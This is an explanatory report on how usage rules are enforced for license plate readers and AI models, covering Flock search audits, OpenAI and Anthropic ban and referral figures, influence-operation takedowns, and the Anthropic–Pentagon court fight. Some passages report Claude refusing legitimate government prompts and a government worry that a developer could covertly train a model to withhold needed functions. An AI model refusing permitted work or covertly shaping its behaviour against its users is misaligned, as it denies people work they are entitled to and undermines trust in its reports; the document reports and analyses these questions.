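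Yearly outside audits of more than 500 agencies would be expensive. It would be cheaper for the state to choose 50 agencies at random and trace the searches those agencies had already checked. If the state's reviewers found improper searches that an agency had passed, they would know not to trust its other results. The agencies would also have a reason to be careful, since they wouldn't know which of them the state would choose.

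Flock's software needs less staff time than a manual audit, because people review only the searches it flags. But Flock also sells the system that the software monitors, and it won't disclose the criteria for flagging a search because people who misuse the system could learn to avoid being flagged. That is a fair reason not to publish the exact thresholds, but an outside evaluator could still test the software in confidence.

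### Should police publish their search logs?

A public log of license plate searches lets anyone look for misuse, including people who would recognize the name of an officer who searched for their plate. The largest collection of these logs is Have I Been Flocked, the website that helped expose misuse in Braselton and Milwaukee. It lists about 233 million searches for 4.7 million plates.

Publication also makes it harder for a department to hide searches, because a nationwide search appears in the logs of thousands of other agencies even if the department refuses to release its own. An Indiana man found 63 searches of his plate on the site, and reporters confirmed dozens of them using records from departments in other states, according to WDRB.

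A suspicious entry in a public log doesn't prove a violation. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* describes 400 searches for one plate, logged with the reason "sus", and acknowledges that they aren't hard evidence of anything. The searches do justify an investigation, which would need the police's case files.

The objections to publishing are serious. A log can reveal whom the police are investigating, and a suspect who found his plate in it could switch cars or destroy evidence. The plates may also belong to victims and witnesses. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that a handful of departments have released logs without removing the plates, exposing many active investigations and millions of people whose plates police had searched for.

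Redaction can fail too. Alameda's police blacked out the officers' names and search terms in the published memo on their ten audited searches, but anyone could select and copy the text underneath. City staff fixed the file in May 2026.

Flock responded to the leaks by threatening the website and limiting what public records requests can reveal. According to HaveIBeenFlocked, the company removed officers' names and license plates from the logs of outside searches. This protects drivers and investigations, but it also hides the most useful pattern, because without names and plates an officer's 179 searches for two people look like unrelated entries.

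Departments could avoid much of this conflict by replacing each officer's name and each plate number with a random code that stays the same throughout the log. Readers could then see that one officer had run 179 searches for the same two plates, without learning the officer's name or the plate numbers. The department could delay publication by several months to protect active cases, and give an independent auditor the key to the codes. Drivers who feared a stalker would still need a way to ask about searches of their own plates. Someone outside the police department should handle those requests, because the stalker could be an officer or even the chief.

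## Do AI developers enforce their own usage policies?

Public records laws helped victims and reporters obtain Flock's logs, but they don't cover an AI company's logs. The company usually has better evidence of misuse than a police auditor does. A license plate log contains whatever reason the officer chose to type, while a chatbot's log can contain the whole conversation. Sometimes the request itself violates the policy, as when a user asks for malware. Software can also check every conversation rather than a sample.

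OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have described how they enforce their policies and published some figures, but they give much more detail about the process than about how well it works.

### From the terms of service to the ban

Users accept the policy as part of the terms of service, and developers limit who may open an account. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, for example, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account in an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. OpenAI also tries to predict users' ages. In October 2026 it announced tighter limits on weapons information for anyone it believes is under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

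Once a user has access, the next control is the model itself, which developers train to refuse forbidden requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes training Claude to judge why content is harmful instead of relying on a memorized list of banned topics. This helps Claude recognize disguised forbidden requests, but it can still misjudge a request.

A refusal blocks one request, but the user can still make others. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert influence operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

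Developers therefore also run classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "malware request" or "harmless". Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can monitor a conversation as it happens. OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

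Trained staff then assess what the software flagged. They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior, and they can dismiss the case, send it for closer review or find a violation. It isn't clear that a person reads every flagged conversation. OpenAI's April 2026 post, which is mainly about violence, describes human assessment as a regular step. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated a week later, says only that the team "may review flagged content".

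The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a warning as a chance to change course before the company restricts or closes the account. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy for attempts to plan violence. When it finds an offense that justifies a ban, it aims to revoke access immediately, and it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

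Users banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can appeal. OpenAI says it may give them the reasons for its decision, and it reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. At Anthropic, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form.

### Rules that a conversation can't settle

Even a full conversation doesn't always show whether a user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as housing, employment, migration and law enforcement. If a landlord had ChatGPT score 200 rental applications, OpenAI's log would show the applications and the scores, but not whether the landlord read the applications before rejecting anyone. Los Angeles police had the same problem with their face search form, which didn't record where a photo came from.

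The policy also forbids academic dishonesty. A request for a five-page essay on *Hamlet* might come from a student who plans to hand it in or from a teacher who wants a sample to discuss in class. OpenAI could ask the user which it is, but it would have no way to verify the answer.

Enforcement is likely to work best where the content alone breaks the rule. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example. Developers use hash matching, which converts an uploaded image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. Developers don't need to know why the user uploaded the image.

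From January to June 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares files against lists of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet on any list, and 193 concerned other offenses such as grooming. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports by OpenAI over the same months, more than eight times as many. The gap could reflect more users, more uploaded images or better detection, so it doesn't show which company has the larger problem.

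### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, includes the total number of accounts the company has banned and the numbers of appeals and overturned bans. OpenAI's transparency page has no equivalent total. The table adds earlier figures from Anthropic's February 2025 and January 2026 reports.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
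|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The number of bans had fallen to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's August 2025 report, but was more than 16 times as high a year later. The page includes no explanation for the increase. Anthropic may have gained many more users, improved its detection or faced a wave of automated sign-ups.

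The total also combines very different offenses, from opening an account in an unsupported region to using one to plan an attack, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. In 2025 the company said it banned accounts for violating its usage policy. Since January 2026 its description has also included breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic was already using the broader description when it reported 1.45 million bans, so the change in wording can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million.

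People probably did not review all these bans. At five minutes each, 11.4 million reviews would take 950,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for about 950 people. Software probably made most of the decisions, so the appeals are an important check on its accuracy.

Somewhat worryingly, bans overturned on appeal rose about 25-fold between the last two periods in the table, while bans rose nearly eightfold. The software may have become less accurate, or the reviewers more willing to admit mistakes. Some of the 398,000 appeals may have been undecided at the end of June, in which case the success rate among decided appeals was above 11%.

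The number of wrongful bans could be much higher than 42,000, because most banned users never appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably well below that, since users who know they deserved their ban have less reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff review a few thousand randomly chosen bans that nobody appealed and publishing the share that were mistakes.

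### Why a count of bans gives no violation rate

Suppose a developer has *N* accounts, a share *v* of which break the policy. Its systems catch a share *d* of the violators and wrongly ban a share *f* of everyone else. The number of bans is then

*N* × [*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*].

The developer knows *N* and the number of bans, but that leaves three unknowns. With 100 million accounts and 1 million bans, all of these would fit:

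| Share of accounts in violation | Share of violators caught | Share of innocent accounts banned | Wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| About 1% | 50% | 0.5% | About 495,000 |

In the first case, enforcement is perfect. In the second, nine out of ten violators keep their accounts, and in the third, nearly half of the banned users did nothing wrong. An outsider who sees only "1 million bans" can't tell these cases apart, and a rise to 2 million could mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes.

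An account doesn't always correspond to one person. A spammer with 1,000 accounts can receive 1,000 bans, while a company with thousands of employees might use the model through a single account.

To estimate the violation rate, a developer would have to review a random sample of accounts that its systems hadn't flagged and estimate how many violators the systems had missed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures don't include such an estimate.

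The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish more detailed figures on how they moderate content. These figures are useful but easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions, such as removing it and closing the account. OpenAI also files warnings under a heading for suspended service, so the total for "suspensions" includes users who never lost access.

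Response times have a similar problem. For each broad category, OpenAI takes the median response time in each subcategory and publishes the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 reports with a median of one hour, and another has a single report that took 99 hours. The published figure would be 50 hours, although OpenAI handled at least half of the reports within about an hour.

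The letter covers ChatGPT and its search tool, customized versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It doesn't list the API, which lets businesses build OpenAI's models into their own products.

### Two false fronts

OpenAI also publishes accounts of individual investigations, which are better evidence of enforcement than a total because they show what the company found and did. On October 8, 2026, it announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign and an Iranian one. It named the campaigns "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

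The Russian operators ran a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the center had recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was the researchers' own work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the operators' claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

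Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets. The operators had used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and write the pitches. They had also used it to produce batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

A classifier that looked at one request at a time could easily have missed this, because improving an article or drafting an email to an editor is normally allowed. The violation was the use of false identities, and to establish it, investigators had to connect the accounts with each other and with material published elsewhere.

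The bans came late, however. The first Iranian article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The Russian operators had been using the service despite being in a country where OpenAI doesn't allow it.

The effect of the bans is also hard to judge. The operators lost access to ChatGPT but kept their researchers and their contacts at news outlets. OpenAI didn't name the publications that ran the Iranian articles, so readers can't check the articles or tell whether the outlets removed them.

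Some banned groups come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title warns that such groups may use different models at different stages of a campaign. Each developer may then see only a part that looks harmless, and a ban by one doesn't apply to the others.

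OpenAI has continued to find new cases. In August 2026 it banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States.

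The users in that case had ChatGPT polish their work reports, as did the Iranian operators and the person linked to Chinese law enforcement. Such work reports are unusually clear evidence of a campaign's purpose. OpenAI can disclose only the campaigns it notices, so its published cases probably overrepresent users who explained their plans to the chatbot.

### More than 200 referrals to police

OpenAI contacts the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A conversation can meet this standard even if the user doesn't name a target, a weapon and a time. Staff use structured criteria to assess the most serious cases, with help from mental health and behavioral experts on the difficult ones.

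OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to an arrest.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son.

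If those dates are right, police arrested him around June 20. OpenAI must have made that referral before July, so it can't be one of the 200.

His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a threat the user wrote unprompted looks different from one written as part of a story the chatbot was helping to tell. Courts will have trouble judging such evidence if they see only half of the conversation, just as an auditor can't judge an AI-written police report without the original draft.

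Referring too few users is also dangerous. In September, the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify authorities about the chats of the person responsible for a shooting in Tumbler Ridge (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A lawsuit like this gives developers a strong incentive to refer more doubtful cases, and a mistaken referral harms the user.

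OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with anonymized examples and data on how well the safeguards work. The company hasn't said which data it will include. The number of referrals that police judged worth investigating would be among the most useful figures, because it would give some idea of how often OpenAI is wrong.

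### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside researchers can read the policies much more easily than they can observe enforcement. In a 2024 survey of 30 developers' policies, Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, while the Technology Innovation Institute's policy in the United Arab Emirates had six. Twenty-six policies prohibited misinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons and only seven surveillance.

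A policy that lists more restrictions isn't necessarily stricter, because all 30 policies banned illegal content, which covers many uses they didn't name. Developers of open-weight models listed an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for other developers, even though they have much less power to enforce them. Klyman suggests several reasons, including that many of them use standard licenses and that a developer gives up little by adding a rule it can't enforce against individual users anyway.

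Only three of the ten developers in the 2023 Stanford study disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they took action. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current documents are clearly better, at least at describing the enforcement process.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which continues the Stanford project, asks developers to disclose, among other things, a model's usage by country, its five leading business users and its five largest government contracts. This information would help outsiders work out who uses a model and where violations would matter most. But the index measures disclosure, so a developer could score well on these questions while enforcing its policy badly.

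Laws don't necessarily require developers to enforce their usage policies either. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models disclose these policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but Klyman notes that it doesn't require enforcement. China's 2023 rules do require providers to act against illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service.

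By 2024, researchers who tested whether models follow the policies had repeatedly got the models to produce forbidden content despite the safeguards. Klyman concluded that even developers who control access to their models probably can't enforce their policies in many cases. Models and filters have changed a lot since then, so these results are a poor guide to how often today's models fail.

These tests also show only what a determined user could get from the model, not whether the developer later noticed and closed the account. For a fuller test, researchers could send harmless imitations of forbidden requests from ordinary accounts, then record how many the model refused and how many led to a warning or a ban. Sending ordinary requests from similar accounts for comparison would also show how often the developer wrongly penalizes users.

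### Where the developer can't see

Business customers often use the API to offer a model to their own users, so the developer may see a prompt without knowing who wrote it. Anthropic ties its warnings to thresholds of violations across a customer's whole API account. Suppose a tutoring company has 50,000 students, and one of them repeatedly asks for malware. The company might get no warning if the student's requests stay below the threshold. If they exceed it, Anthropic can warn the company but may have to rely on the company to find the student.

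Some customers also don't want the developer to store their data. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but without a stored copy, a reviewer can't return to the conversation after a complaint. Misuse that develops slowly is also harder to find, and OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. A developer could delete the text but keep a count of each customer's flagged requests, though nobody could later check whether the flags were right.

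Enforcement is more complicated when cloud companies resell models, because developers' policies differ. In 2024 Amazon Web Services offered models from seven developers, including its own. Klyman compared their policies across all 127 categories and found that Anthropic's agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. To enforce every policy, a reseller would have to build separate checks for each model or apply the strictest version of every rule to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that resellers were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Anthropic describes its hash matching as covering its own services, so its figures for abuse images probably leave out customers who use Claude through another company.

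Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has no logs to review and no account to close. In theory, it could sue a user who breaks the license, but these are copyright licenses, and it isn't clear that copyright protects models. According to one legal analysis that Klyman cites, a developer also can't sue people who receive the model from somebody else. Large companies will probably follow the license anyway because their lawyers don't want to test the question in court, but someone planning a crime has less reason to follow it.

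The developer's remaining option is to limit what the model can do before releasing it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

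This approach needs no monitoring and works even if users never read the license. But it can't distinguish between users. A security team testing its own network loses the same abilities as a criminal, and Moonshot can't restore them for the security team alone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could allow such work for customers it has checked and withdraw permission if they abuse it.

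### The case against watching more closely

Better enforcement usually requires developers to read more of what users write. Users tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, so reviewing unflagged conversations would expose private details about some people who had done nothing suspicious. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but governments can still request conversations that a developer stores for enforcement. OpenAI's transparency page lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

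Stricter detection also produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 breaks the policy, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Human review could remove most of these mistakes, but only if the developer pays for enough reviewers and gives them the surrounding conversation.

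A mistaken ban can disrupt the work of people who depend on the service, and Anthropic warns that some banned users may not be able to export all their data. It can also put a whole organization on hold for unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. Anthropic posted a notice on its appeals page telling users to expect slower replies than normal because of a recent launch.

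Researchers may have to break a policy to find out whether a model's safeguards work. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers that found none had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. Without it, a researcher who tests enforcement thoroughly could lose access before finishing.

Developers could solve much of this by registering researchers privately and protecting their accounts from permanent bans, without identifying them to the classifiers or reviewers. The researchers would agree on the test requests in advance and publish how many the company caught.

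## Can a developer hold a government to its restrictions?

A developer can close an ordinary user's account, but a military is much harder to control. It may run the model on a classified network, where the developer can't see any prompts, and it can punish a company that refuses its terms. Anthropic faced both problems in its 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Microsoft had more success in 2025, when it cut off some services to Israel's defense ministry.

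### A policy that Anthropic couldn't enforce

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its public policy and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

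Anthropic had almost no way to enforce these two rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes them as purely contractual limits. A monitor in the government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company couldn't alter it or shut it down. Much of this comes from an Anthropic executive's sworn statement, which the government didn't rebut.

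If a military analyst had used Claude to track thousands of Americans through their phone records, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from news reports, if at all. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke either rule, but Anthropic was in no position to know whether it had.

### From contract talks to exclusion

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

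Around this time, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. The Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, later wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The Pentagon counted the question against Anthropic, although asking a contractor was one of the few checks the company could make without access to the logs.

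Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Amodei did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

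Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban.

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. The day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

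Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The company had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. A developer that cared only about money would therefore have accepted the clause.

### The government's case

The government argued that elected leaders decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a company's terms of service shouldn't add limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer responding to an attack might not have time for that call.

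The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic could put into a model before delivery. At first, Michael warned that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim and focused on updates. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train a new version to follow the company's moral and policy judgments, and that the military might not notice until the model failed to perform a needed task.

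Thayer (2026) put the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

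### The company's case

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. He told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so "all lawful uses" would allow some uses that Congress had never considered.

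He also said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

That answers much of the government's argument about a veto, because a supplier that offers to leave has little control over its customer. It answers the concern about updates less well. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it, but a test can miss a restriction that takes effect only in rare situations. The Pentagon also said it couldn't easily avoid Claude by canceling its own contract, because other contractors build the model into their products.

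### Two laws, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. The laws look similar, but the differences in their definitions of a supply chain risk mattered a great deal:

| | Section 3252 (military procurement law) | Section 4713 (2018 supply chain law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
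| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the first law was aimed at hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. As evidence, she cited Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press.

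The Pentagon's decision process was also suspicious. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did so instead. He finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but it didn't give the company a way to enforce its policy. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

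The appeals court in Washington considered only the second designation. In April it refused to pause that designation during the case, so defense contractors couldn't use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported. In September it upheld the designation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about the Pentagon's motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the Constitution doesn't protect such a refusal in the same way as the company's views on AI safety.

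### When a safeguard counts as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) matters beyond this one contract because of how the majority treated Claude's trained restrictions. The judges noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that this had stopped government users more than once. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

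The majority reasoned that a supplier that can make a product refuse a task can "manipulate" it so as to "deny" its function. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon couldn't be expected to keep using an old version forever.

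This reasoning could cover a lot of ordinary software. A company might program its drones not to fly near civilian airports, which also denies the military a function it may want. The law also requires an official to find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority didn't require the Pentagon to examine every possible use of Claude before making a "clean break".

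Developers will find it almost impossible to enforce a restriction on a classified network if it exists only in the contract. Training the model to refuse is far more effective, but under this ruling it can help justify excluding the company. Developers can still offer restricted models, and a government can still accept them, but insisting on the restrictions has become riskier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words like "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive acts. She thought Congress hadn't meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment. Her reading fits the surrounding words better, although the majority is right that Congress used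 broader terms in 2018 than in the older law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

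By November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear Anthropic's case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

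A win might also come too late to affect how the military uses Claude. In September, Pentagon officials expected to move all classified AI work to other models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had secured the guarantees Anthropic couldn't get. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, OpenAI relies on its own usage constraints instead of protections written into the contract.

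The contract extracts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit mostly repeats rules that the military already has to follow, so it is weaker than Anthropic's outright ban. After criticism, OpenAI announced an additional term that the models must not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Proving a violation would require showing what the user intended, the same problem that police auditors face with license plate searches.

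OpenAI's plan for checking compliance was stronger than Anthropic's. The company said it would provide the models only through the cloud, run its own classifiers on their use and involve employees with security clearances. If this works as described, someone outside the military could notice a forbidden use. The public would still depend on OpenAI's word, because cleared employees can't publish what they see on a classified system.

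The appeals ruling also makes those classifiers legally risky for OpenAI. If one blocked a lawful military request, OpenAI would be denying the Pentagon a function of its product, much as the majority said Anthropic had done.

The Pentagon was also testing models from Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Under Hegseth's January order, any contracts with those companies should also contain the "any lawful use" clause. If that clause is the only limit on use, the government's own lawyers and inspectors mainly decide what is allowed, with some oversight from Congress and the courts.

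### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's terms prohibited using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians.

The company hadn't discovered this itself. In May 2025, after employees protested against its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged at the time that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

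After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The reviewers could examine Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They didn't open the files the Israeli defense ministry had stored, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that these records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Billing records can show how much data a customer stores but not whether the files contain phone calls or drone footage. The journalists had sources who knew what was in the files, and Smith acknowledged that these sources had information Microsoft couldn't access.

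Microsoft then disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued other work for Israel and said the decision wouldn't affect the cybersecurity services it provided there.

Microsoft's sanction probably did little to protect the people whose calls Unit 8200 had recorded. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its own services, but it could not make the unit delete anything.

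### Who had the evidence, and who had the power?

| | Anthropic and the Pentagon | OpenAI and the Pentagon | Microsoft and Israel's defense ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | Anthropic, until the Pentagon demanded its own clause | Both, starting from the Pentagon's clause | Microsoft, in its standard terms |
| Who held the logs? | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon, with some access for OpenAI through its classifiers | The ministry held the files; Microsoft held billing and business records |
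| Who found the breach or dispute? | No known breach; the dispute arose in contract talks | OpenAI's classifiers or cleared staff would have to notice a breach | Journalists with inside sources |
| What could the developer do? | Refuse new terms or sue | Block requests or end the contract | Disable services, which it did |

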